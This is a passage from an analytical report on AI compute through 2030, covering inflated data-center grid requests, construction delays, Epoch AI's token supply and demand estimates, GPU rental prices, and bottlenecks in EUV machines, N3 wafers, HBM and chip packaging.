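Between 10% and 20% of raw requests and about half of advanced ones look credible. None of these figures is a count of finished buildings. AEP Ohio's pipeline, for example, fell from 30 GW to 5.64 GW once the utility began charging for requests, so the lower figure is the capacity that developers would pay to keep in line.

An audit in Texas should soon provide better evidence of how many requests are real. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a check of every data center seeking a grid connection, and developers must now disclose substantially similar requests elsewhere. ERCOT (2026) is inspecting some sites, will disqualify developers who do not respond, and must file its report on December 10. In its early review, only about 18 percent of the first 290 technical models were acceptable as submitted.

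The audit has also held up real projects. ERCOT stopped approving new connections for large data centers and cryptocurrency sites until the audit is finished. This delayed 17 projects with a planned peak of 6.6 GW that had already cleared every other step. BloombergNEF warned that the delays could cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

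### The London Economics test

London Economics International tried to settle the question with chips rather than paperwork. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that warns against speculative spending on power plants and pipelines, commissioned the work. The consultants reasoned that if the forecasts for the United States need more chips than the world can make, some of the data centers behind them cannot exist. Their test has four steps:

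1. Add the data center forecasts of the grid operators and utilities that publish them, which cover about 77 percent of the American power system. Demand rises from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030, or by 57 GW. Where a forecaster gave a range, the consultants took the low end.
2. Estimate the power that each AI chip brings with it. They started from the most efficient chip of 2023, assumed that computing uses 59 percent of the electricity and added cooling. The result was about 1,500 W in 2025, rising about 3 percent a year to 1,750 W in 2030.
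3. Divide the new demand by the power per chip. The forecasts would need an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.
4. Estimate world output. Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped 3.85 million data center chips in 2023. The consultants raised that by 19 percent for 2024, 11 percent for 2025, 10 percent a year through 2028 and 7.6 percent after that, which gives 7.9 million chips in 2030 and an average growth rate of 10.7 percent.

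From 2025 to 2030, that output would fill 63 GW of data centers worldwide. Meeting the American forecasts alone would take 90 percent of it, although the United States accounts for slightly less than half of global chip demand. London Economics International concluded that the forecasts were not credible.

The fourth step is the weak one. Its growth rates come from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, which also makes chips for phones, cars and washing machines. AI chips are a small part of that output, so their production can grow much faster than the industry's by taking factory space from other products. The starting figure is also too low, because it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

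Epoch AI estimates that 20 million H100e had shipped by the end of 2025, about three times the stock of a year earlier, which implies sales of about 13 million that year. At around 1.1 million H100e per gigawatt, those chips needed about 12 GW of IT load, or 14.5 GW with the study's allowance for cooling. The study's assumptions give 7.7 GW for the same year, partly because its figures for power per chip are lower. A Blackwell chip and its share of the server draw 2,090 W before cooling, more than the study's projection for a chip in 2030.

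The growth rates differ even more. The computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency improves 1.4-fold, so the electricity those chips need grows about 1.8-fold a year. London Economics International assumed the equivalent of 1.12-fold.

An 80 percent growth rate is not a reasonable assumption through 2030, because it would produce chips for almost 600 GW, several times all the plans in the raw total. A fairer test keeps the measured starting point and assumes slower growth. The table also scales the 57 GW up to 74 GW to cover the 23 percent of the power system that the study left out.

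| Assumption about chip supply | World supply, 2025–2030 | US share at 57 GW | US share at 74 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Economics International | 63 GW | 90% | 117% |
| Measured 2025 sales, then 12% growth a year | about 120 GW | 48% | 62% |
| Measured 2025 sales, then 36% growth a year | about 215 GW | 27% | 34% |

TrendForce forecasts that AI server shipments will grow 36 percent in 2027. At that pace, meeting the American forecasts of 2025 would take only about a third of the world's chips. Even at the study's slow growth rate, correcting the first year brings the American share close to half. The finding that chip makers could not meet those forecasts therefore does not hold.

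The method still works when a forecast is inflated enough. Texas's preliminary forecast for 2029 is about 190 GW above its record peak. Data center developers account for more than 87 percent of the requests behind such numbers, so perhaps 165 GW would need AI chips or other servers. If chip sales grew 36 percent a year, the chips sold worldwide from 2026 through 2029 would fill about 130 GW. Texas alone would need more than that, and it would need over half of the world's supply even if sales kept growing 80 percent a year.

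### How late do projects run?

Data centers can't use chips or power until they are built, and many are late. Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data to utilities, energy companies and investors, tracks 777 large data centers announced since 2024. In March it counted at least 16 GW due worldwide in 2026, of which only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had passed no milestone since the announcement, although construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. It expected 30 to 50 percent of the year's capacity to be late. It also found that 26 percent of the capacity expected in 2025 was late, and that developers of another 10 percent of projects had pushed back their opening dates.

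A Bloomberg article of April 1 used these figures, and other outlets soon claimed that developers were delaying or canceling half of America's 2026 data centers. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis in June, disputed that claim, mainly because of its denominator. Satellite images showed that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves, not counting the many gigawatts that developers were building to lease. Most of the capacity that Sightline Climate considered at risk came from announcements that SemiAnalysis had never included in its 2026 forecast. Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1 percent for the hyperscalers' own sites in North America and by less than 5 percent for leased ones.

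SemiAnalysis sells the forecast it was defending, and a forecast that doesn't change isn't necessarily accurate. But SemiAnalysis is probably right about the denominator. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported Sightline Climate's count for 2025 as nearly 6 GW, a record. By Epoch AI's estimates, the chips that started running that year needed 7 to 10 GW of IT load. Some of those chips went into older buildings, but Sightline Climate's list still looks incomplete.

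Knuhtsen and colleagues acknowledge that projects run late. They describe a New Jersey site where the developer promised the cloud company Nebius 100 MW by the end of 2025 but had only about 25 MW running in mid-December. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took far longer than putting up the walls. Oracle's campus in New Mexico faces a longer delay. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027. By then, the developers had switched from gas turbines to fuel cells after trouble over air permits. The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline, and the state refused to let it cross public land. A federal review followed, and SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029.

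A third vendor's estimate falls between these two. SynMax, which sells satellite data, expected 14 to 16 GW in 2026, or 67 to 76 percent of the 21 GW in the headlines (*2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers*).

A late project still arrives, however, and its capacity counts toward the following year. Let s be the share of each year's planned capacity that slips by one year, and g the yearly growth of the plans. The capacity that opens in a year, as a fraction of the plan, is then:

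**1 − s + s ÷ (1 + g)**

If plans grow by 60 percent a year, as TrendForce expects of the largest cloud companies' spending in 2027, slippage of 26 to 36 percent lowers that year's total by only 10 to 14 percent, because projects delayed from 2026 fill much of the gap. Slippage of 50 percent lowers it by 19 percent. If building stays level over four years, the loss almost disappears, except for sites such as the one in New Mexico that slip by two years or more.

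### Overbuilding or shortage

McKinsey accepts that the request lists are badly inflated but still expects the United States to run short of power. It forecasts 84 GW of new IT load by 2030, which it converts to about 120 GW of new power demand. The country has roughly 40 GW of spare generation that operators can call on, and companies have committed to build about 100 GW more. Between 50 and 75 GW of old coal and gas plants will probably retire. That leaves 65 to 90 GW to meet the new demand, a shortfall of 30 to 55 GW.

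In July 2025 London Economics International considered 57 GW of growth, or 74 GW for the whole country, implausibly high. McKinsey's forecast is higher, even though the firm discards eight ninths of the requests. The forecast relies on announced projects, secured grid connections and published spending plans, so it could include some of the same double counting, and McKinsey advises power companies that gain from building. But its view that underbuilding is the more immediate risk does not depend on treating all the requests as real.

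McKinsey also argues that spare power plants would find other customers, unlike the excess fiber-optic cable that telephone companies laid around 2000. But overestimating electricity demand has proved costly before. In the 1970s, utilities in the Pacific Northwest expected electricity use to grow by about 7 percent a year, and the Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of public utilities, began building five nuclear plants. Demand growth slowed, costs soared, and the agency finished only one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the others, at the time the largest municipal default in American history. Customers in the region spent decades paying for the remaining two, which also never ran.

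The comparison fits the utilities better than the labs. A developer can cancel a data center within months, as Microsoft showed in 2025 when it paused three projects in Ohio worth $1 billion. A utility that orders a gas plant for that customer expects to recover the cost over 30 to 40 years, but the data center may last only about 15. Overbuilt power would cost households money but, unlike a shortage, would not prevent anyone from building AI capacity.

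### A discounted total

The raw total for 2027 through 2030 consists of company plans, so it does not need the steep discount applied to utility requests, but it does count some capacity twice. To correct for this, the table starts with the nine cloud companies' spending and adds only the capacity that their budgets are unlikely to cover. The remaining amounts are judgments, explained in the last column.

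| Plan | Raw, 2027–2030 (GW) | Discounted (GW) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine cloud providers | 60–100 | 48–90 | 10–20% of capex goes to warehouses, offices and ordinary servers |
| OpenAI, secured capacity | 7.5 | 0–2 | cloud companies own most of it; Georgia power arrives from 2028 to 2032 |
| OpenAI, rest of the 30 GW target | 17 | 0–4 | only the first phase in Ohio is far enough along |
| Anthropic | 10 | 1–3 | Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of it |
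| CoreWeave | 8 | 3–6 | goal for 2030, and 1.7 GW should already be running by the end of 2026 |
| **Total** | **about 103–143** | **about 52–105** | |

About half to three quarters of the raw total remains after adjustment. For 2027 alone, the same adjustments and a 10 to 14 percent loss to delays reduce 26 to 36 GW to roughly 12 to 24 GW. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) gives a similar estimate based on announcements. The market research firm counted more than 200 GW of announced capacity worldwide and expected just over 100 GW to open within five years, including about 80 GW within four.

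The upper half of both ranges is more likely. Chips sold in 2025 already needed about 12 GW of IT load, so the bottom of the 2027 range would mean no increase after two years of rising sales. The bottom also assumes $100 billion per gigawatt, more than buyers currently pay on average. The list leaves out SpaceXAI's expansion, most of the smaller cloud companies and government-backed projects.

Spending after 2027 is the largest unknown. If the nine companies raised it by 20 percent a year instead of keeping it level, and prices stayed the same, their part of the total would grow by about a third, to between 64 and 121 GW. Most of the money for those years is uncommitted, and the companies can cut their spending as easily as raise it.

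## Is use of AI growing faster than the hardware that serves it?

The totals above describe what companies plan to build, which is a poor guide to how much AI people will use. Cloud companies could add 100 GW by 2030 when customers want only half that much, or twice as much. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) is the fullest attempt to compare use with hardware. It estimates how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce each second and how many tokens users might want.

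### How many tokens can the chips produce?

The answer depends on the AI model, because larger models need more hardware for each token. Epoch AI chose Kimi K2.6, an openly available model from the Chinese lab Moonshot with one trillion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For the hardware, it counted every Blackwell chip that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s make up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed that they all sit in racks of 72 connected chips.

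A rack handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and saves the intermediate results in the KV cache. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and for every token it must fetch the model's weights and the KV cache from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside each processor. The rack can calculate and move data at the same time, so each stage takes as long as the slower of those two tasks.

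With a prompt of 8,000 tokens, an answer of 1,000 and B users sharing a rack, the times in milliseconds are:

| Stage | Calculating | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill (reading the prompt) | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode (writing the answer) | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

Calculation sets the pace of reading, and memory bandwidth sets the pace of writing. The 868 milliseconds come from loading 500 GB of weights a thousand times, once for each token of the answer, at 576 TB a second. Operators can overlap the stages, so that processors with nothing to do during decode start on the next users' prompts. A full cycle then takes:

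**T = max( 1.5 × B , 869 + 0.5 × B )**

Loading the model's weights and doing the computation take equal time at about 869 users. Below that number, extra users add little time because they share the loading of the weights. Above it, the processors are full and each extra user slows the others down. At 869 users, a rack finishes 869 answers in 1.3 seconds, or about 670,000 tokens a second. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the two times are equal at only about 130 users, because the computation for attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it, grows with the square of the prompt's length.

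Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's architecture, from a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis maintains. It then adjusted the formulas to fit the results, assuming that processors reach 65 percent of their rated speed, memory reaches 30 percent of its rated bandwidth, and each step loses 5 milliseconds. This cut the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. The 400,000 figure is still an extrapolation, because the largest test runs used far fewer chips than a full rack.

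Epoch AI's totals for all Blackwell chips range from 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on prompt length. The last column here adds the input tokens the chips would process while producing that output.

| Prompt and answer (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | about 156 billion |
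| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | about 65 billion |

The 40-fold range shrinks to less than threefold once the count includes prompts. Much of the apparent uncertainty about supply therefore comes from not knowing how many prompt tokens the chips process for each token they generate.

### How many tokens do users want?

Nobody can observe demand directly, so Epoch AI extrapolated from heavy users. There are about 30 million software engineers, and 47 percent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day, which suggests about 14 million daily users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or roughly 1 million output tokens each per day. If all 14 million engineers used that many, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens at Kimi K2.6's prices. At that rate,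 the 14 million engineers would need 4 billion a second.

Epoch AI measured growth in AI use with two counts of tokens processed by providers, Google's own and a worldwide estimate by the newsletter Exponential View. Both were rising about tenfold a year. Computing power was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. The slower of the two sets the long-run pace, so Epoch AI expected capacity to serve a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year.

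If supply starts at S and demand at D, the time until they meet is:

**t = ln( S ÷ D ) ÷ ln( 10 ÷ 3.4 )**

The supply figure describes chips sold by the end of 2025. Installation takes a quarter or two, so most of them would have been running by May 2026, when Epoch AI published its demand figures. Counting from that month gives these dates:

| Prompt length | Demand starts at 200 million | Demand starts at 4 billion |
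|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | autumn 2030 | late 2027 |
| 25,000 tokens | mid-2029 | autumn 2026 |
| 128,000 tokens | early 2027 | already eight times too high |

The growth rates are so far apart that a twentyfold difference in starting demand moves the date by less than three years. Increasing prompt length from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 moves it by more than three years. Epoch AI took 25,000 tokens as typical for coding agents, programs that work through a task in many steps. In 432,000 coding-agent requests that SemiAnalysis collected, the median prompt had 96,000 tokens, which would put most agents closer to the bottom row.

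### How far can the comparison be trusted?

The tenfold growth rate is the weakest number in this comparison. Google and Exponential View counted tokens that providers delivered, so those tokens cannot have outgrown supply. If deliveries grew tenfold while hardware capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4 times, the remaining factor of three most likely came from smaller models, better software and fuller use of chips. Epoch AI itself suggests that efficiency enabled much of the growth. Prices also fell. OpenAI's GPT-4o cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4 did at launch, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes research showing that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. Some of the tenfold growth is therefore a response to lower prices, and it would slow if prices stopped falling.

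The token counts also combine input and output. If the average prompt grew from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens while answers stayed at 1,000, the total would nearly triple with no increase in output. The worldwide count of 5 billion tokens a second includes prompts, so it has to be compared with a capacity that includes them too. Blackwell chips could process 65 billion to 180 billion tokens a second, so the count is only 3 to 8 percent of their capacity.

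The upper demand figure looks too high. Apple's $300 a day is a ceiling for some engineers, and 14 million people spending that much would pay $1.5 trillion a year. The figure also depends on Kimi K2.6's low prices. With Claude Opus 4.7, $300 buys only 5 million output tokens, which lowers worldwide demand to about 0.8 billion tokens a second. Supply also falls if everyone uses a larger model. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guesses that half of its price is margin, so serving it might take 3.75 times the hardware. With 25,000-token prompts, supply would drop from 6 billion to 1.6 billion tokens a second. That is twice the demand, compared with 1.5 times in the original figures, so model size changes the answer little as long as the supply and demand estimates assume the same size.

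Coding agents may also need less hardware than the bottom row implies. Epoch AI assumed that a rack processes every prompt from scratch, but an agent sends almost the same conversation again at each step, and a provider that has kept the KV cache can skip most of that processing. Epoch AI assumed that 80 percent of the input came from a cache when it converted Apple's budget into tokens, and applying the same share to the supply side might raise the 500 million severalfold. However, SemiAnalysis says that the caches from long conversations strain HBM capacity, so providers have to move some of the data to slower memory.

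However, the engineers whose use Epoch AI extrapolated from are no longer the heaviest users. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values OpenAI researchers' use of agents at the prices customers pay. Doubling every month would mean a 4,000-fold rise in a year, so it can't last long, but it is a hint of how much skilled people will use agents when their employer supplies the tokens.

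### A second estimate

An estimate based on the tokens providers already deliver avoids guessing how much engineers want, but it needs several corrections. The 3 to 8 percent share assumes that everyone uses a model the size of Kimi K2.6. A model like GPT-5.5 would take 3.75 times the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, which doubles the load on the chips left for users. Providers also need enough chips for the busiest hours, and a peak at twice the average, an invented but modest figure, doubles the load again. Blackwell was only 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, so counting all chips cuts the load by a factor of 2.5. Together, these corrections multiply the load by six and raise the share in use to between 17 and 47 percent.

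At tenfold growth in use and 3.4-fold growth in capacity, that share would reach 100 percent between early 2027 and early 2028. The estimate leans early because most of the tokens Google delivers are probably short search summaries that don't need a model like GPT-5.5.

More recent measurements have changed estimates of supply. In November 2026, Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while its capacity for 8-bit calculations had grown 2.6-fold. Inference means running a trained model. Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that the index behind the first figure accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. Agents depend heavily on memory and these links, so newer hardware helps them more than its speed rating implies.

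Replacing 3.4 with 4.6 in the formula delays the crossing slightly. In the second estimate, the crossing then falls between spring 2027 and autumn 2028. In the earlier table, the date for 25,000-token prompts moves from mid-2029 to autumn 2030 if demand is low, and by less than two months if demand is high.

The 4.6 figure may not hold for long. Some evidence suggests that growth in the computing power of new chips is slowing, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that the slowdown was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform could speed up growth, but the thirtyfold gain in throughput per megawatt that Nvidia reports comes from its own test of an agent workload at 160 tokens a second per user. Nvidia says SemiAnalysis has yet to review the result, and the gain could be very different at a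 slower speed.

### Could there be too much hardware?

Demand looks weaker when measured in dollars. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many chips could be equipped with the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that suppliers should ship from 2025 through 2027, and how many agents those chips could run. Running day and night on today's best models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

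Li and Bye then assumed that only 20 percent of the chips serve paying customers at current prices. Those chips would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has been growing fivefold a year and at that rate would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either customers would have to spend several times more than the trend implies, prices would have to fall, or some of the chips would sit idle. Li and Bye do not predict which will happen.

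Epoch AI published both analyses, about four months apart, and they suggest opposite answers mainly because they measure demand differently. Counting tokens gives equal weight to a token in a search summary that earns nothing and a token in a software engineer's work. Revenue reflects only paid use, and its fivefold growth is close to the 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents. If revenue is the better guide, supply and demand are growing at about the same rate. Lenders have to judge separately whether that revenue can repay the investment.

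### Signs of scarcity in 2026

Customers began to notice a shortage in the spring. In late March, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their allowance faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began to close Sora, its video generator, as the number of developers using its coding agent each week reached four million.

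Usage limits are weaker evidence of a worldwide shortage than they look. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that when Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Labs have to order capacity long before they know how many customers they will have, and Anthropic had ordered cautiously. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. Anthropic has since spent heavily to catch up, and its spending on computing reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

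Chip rental prices cover the whole market, though the measures disagree. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 an hour for actual deals with neoclouds and a median advertised rate of $3.53. At the lower price, an H100 rented continuously for a year would bring in $24,000. The hardware behind it costs about $26,000 by Nvidia's August figures, so a chip that is two generations old can still earn nearly that cost in a year, before electricity and building costs.

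Newer chips rent for more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200, a Blackwell chip, at $9.52 an hour on November 28 and the B300, a later version, at $10.85. At the B200's price, rent would cover roughly $52,000 of hardware in seven or eight months. These are implied prices, and large customers with long contracts surely pay less. Even so, rents this high make a glut in late 2026 unlikely, because owners of idle chips would be undercutting one another.

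### How a gap closes

A shortage of tokens rarely lasts as a line of people waiting for answers. Sellers can raise prices until demand fits supply, and the size of the increase depends on how strongly users react. Let ε be the price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by one percent. If users want D tokens at the old price and chips can produce only S, the price must rise by a factor of:

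**( D ÷ S )^(1/ε)**

When demand at the current price is twice supply, the price doubles if the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 1, rises by 41 percent if ε is 2, and quadruples if ε is 0.5. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 4.6-fold, the ratio of demand to capacity would grow by a factor of 2.2 each year. Axios notes that total spending on computing keeps rising as its unit cost falls, which would fit an elasticity above 1, although some of the rise comes from new users.

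So far the labs have mostly preferred to ration use. Lennart Heim, a researcher who cofounded Epoch AI, told Scientific American that companies would rather limit everyone's use than raise prices, though he expects prices to rise eventually. Flat-price subscriptions make limits almost unavoidable, because a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs about ten times as much to serve. Providers can also ration less visibly through their choice of model. ChatGPT's automatic setting selects the model that answers a question, and Anthropic has made a smaller model the default.

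Small models improve fast enough that most people would probably still get better answers each year. Epoch AI expects the largest models to be used for work that justifies a high price, such as coding. The labs' remaining reserve is the computing they use for research. If OpenAI used all of that to serve customers, its capacity to serve them would double, but at these growth rates demand would use up the extra in eight to eleven months, and OpenAI would have no computing left to train its next model.

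## How much can chip factories make?

AI chips depend on the same few suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon wafers. TSMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, uses them to make AI processors, the newest on N3, its 3-nanometer process. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Packaging plants, most of them TSMC's, then mount each processor and its memory side by side. As with data centers, the scarcest part limits how many finished chips the industry can ship.

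### How AI chips outgrew the factories

The computing power of chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as measured by Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market. The latest figures don't include Rubin, because Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by July. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second quarter, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled.

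Chip factories rarely grow at anything like these rates. Epoch AI's AI Chip Components dataset shows how AI chips managed it. It estimates what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on the parts of their AI chips, and how much of the supply they used:

| Component | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Share of supply, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 2.3× | about 10% |
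| Advanced packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 2.1× | about 87% |
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 2.6× | about 90% |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | 1.9× | – |
| **Total** | **$22.0 billion** | **$52.1 billion** | **2.4×** | |

Component spending grew almost as fast as computing power, so most of the growth came from buying more parts and more expensive ones. In HBM, the four companies also took market share from other buyers. Their share rose from 66 to 90 percent, partly because American export controls cut off Chinese buyers, while the world market roughly doubled from $18 billion to $35 billion. Growth from a rising share, which London Economics International's chip test did not include, is temporary because once AI takes nearly all of a component, its purchases can grow only as fast as factory output.

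### Lithography machines

Chipmakers print the finest layers of a processor with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that do this in volume. Each costs $300 million to $400 million. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that ASML could make about 70 a year. He expected about 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 by 2030.

ASML's plans have since become more ambitious. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reported in October that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028. If those percentages apply to EUV machines, output would rise from 70 to 91 in 2027 and 118 in 2028, passing Patel's figure for 2030 two years early. ASML also sells older types of machine, so the increase may differ between types.

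ASML expects even this expansion to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 and is studying a further increase, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026). *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) describes customers as already eager to place orders for 2030. Some of that demand may be inflated, since a chipmaker that fears a shortage has reason to ask for more machines than it needs. But ordering a $400 million machine is a far stronger commitment than asking a utility for power.

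ASML can't speed up production just by spending more. Each machine contains about 18 extremely precise mirrors from the German optics company Zeiss, and Patel says fewer than a thousand people there probably work on them. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months. Its supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies, many of which would also have to expand.

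### N3 wafers

TSMC reports its N3 revenue but not its wafer count. Epoch AI divides the revenue by an estimated price of $20,000 per wafer, which gives 72,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2024 and 400,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Its total for 2025 is about 1.28 million, about 8 percent more than SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.19 million.

Until 2026, most N3 wafers went into phones and personal computers. Nvidia made its Blackwell chips on an older process, and Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers together. Then the main AI chip families moved to N3 at about the same time: Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3. The processors and network chips that work alongside Rubin use N3 too. In a March 2026 SemiAnalysis article, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of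 N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

In 2026, TSMC can still make more AI chips by making fewer phone chips. Phones were due to use 437,000 N3 wafers that year. Rising memory prices are making phones more expensive, so Chiam and colleagues expected phone makers to cut their orders. If a quarter of those wafers went to AI, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips.

By 2027 TSMC has little N3 capacity left to shift from other products to AI. Raising AI's share of N3 wafers from 60 to 86 percent gives it 1.4 times as many wafers without any new factory. Moving the remaining 14 percent to AI would add only another sixth, and TSMC would have to stop making every other N3 product. The 86 percent already includes the wafers that phone makers give up as they move to N2, TSMC's next process.

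TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its target size. TrendForce reported in April that it was making an exception for N3. TSMC is also converting older 5-nanometer lines, according to Focus Taiwan, a Taiwanese news service. The new factories open over two years:

| Factory | Planned start of N3 production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
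| Kumamoto, Japan, second factory | 2028 |
| Tainan, additional factory | first half of 2028 |

TSMC announced the last of these in October 2026 and moved up the Arizona date, according to 张's *台积电法说会*. It plans record capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected about $75 billion in 2027. Over the next few years it will build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

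None of this can close the gap quickly. TSMC first needs cleanroom space, the dust-free halls that hold the equipment, and a factory takes two to three years to build. Until then, it is running existing lines above their rated capacity and moving some production steps to other plants. According to Patel, when Google asked for many more TPUs after its Gemini models took off in late 2025, TSMC offered 5 to 10 percent more for 2026 and said that any larger increase would have to wait until 2027. On TSMC's October earnings call, chief executive C.C. Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large. *台积电季度净利润创新高* (郑, 2026) reports that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts.

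### High-bandwidth memory

HBM uses the same kind of memory cells as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. To move data faster, manufacturers stack 8 to 12 thin memory dies (a die is one rectangle of silicon cut from a wafer) and connect them with thousands of vertical wires. Chiam and colleagues estimate that each bit of HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, for two main reasons:

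- **Space on the die.** The vertical wires and the circuits that read many bits at once take up room that would otherwise store data.
- **Losses in stacking.** One bad layer or connection can ruin a whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 97 percent chance of surviving, only about 69 percent of stacks work.

If an HBM die needed twice the area per bit (an invented but reasonable figure), stacking losses would raise the ratio to 2 ÷ 0.69, or 2.9. Chiam and colleagues expect the actual ratio to approach four with HBM4, which Rubin uses.

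Because of this ratio, HBM uses a much larger share of DRAM wafers than of DRAM bits. The SemiAnalysis figures imply that HBM demand in 2026 is about 35 billion gigabits, or 9 percent of all DRAM bits. At three times the area per bit, it needs about 22 percent of the wafers. Weaker sales of phones and computers therefore free less capacity for HBM than a count of bits implies. If manufacturers shipped 25 percent fewer of these devices, they would free up bits equal to nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand, but the same wafers would yield only enough HBM to meet about a quarter of that demand.

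Memory makers sold an estimated $11.2 billion of HBM in the last quarter of 2025, and the four AI chip designers bought 97 percent of it. SK Hynix and Micron had sold their whole supply for the year. Micron's HBM revenue nearly doubled in about six months, to almost $2 billion a quarter. Most new DRAM capacity is now going to HBM, but the memory makers also lack cleanroom space, so large additions take as long to build as new processor factories.

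Memory makers also have less reason to favor HBM than before. Ordinary memory has become so expensive that by March 2026 its margins were close to or above those on HBM contracts. Chiam and colleagues think buyers will have to pay more for extra HBM when they negotiate 2027 prices. Nvidia also wants very fast HBM4, which suppliers struggle to make in volume, so some of the memory that factories produce may not be usable in the best chips. SK Hynix and Samsung were closer to Nvidia's target than Micron.

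### Packaging

TSMC joins the processor and memory using CoWoS, which places them on a shared layer of silicon or similar material that carries signals between them. CoWoS capacity was the main bottleneck in 2024. The four AI chip designers used 98 to 99 percent of it around the start of 2025 but only 84 percent at the end of that year, because TSMC had expanded faster than demand. Capacity rose from about 37,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, and analysts expect 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026.

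Packaging lines take less time to build than chip factories. TSMC can also send packaging work to other firms, such as ASE and Amkor, and Intel offers a rival method that Google and Amazon have begun to use. But TSMC said in July 2026 that packaging was still in short supply, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a translated transcript of its earnings call. TSMC added that competing packagers would help its wafer business.

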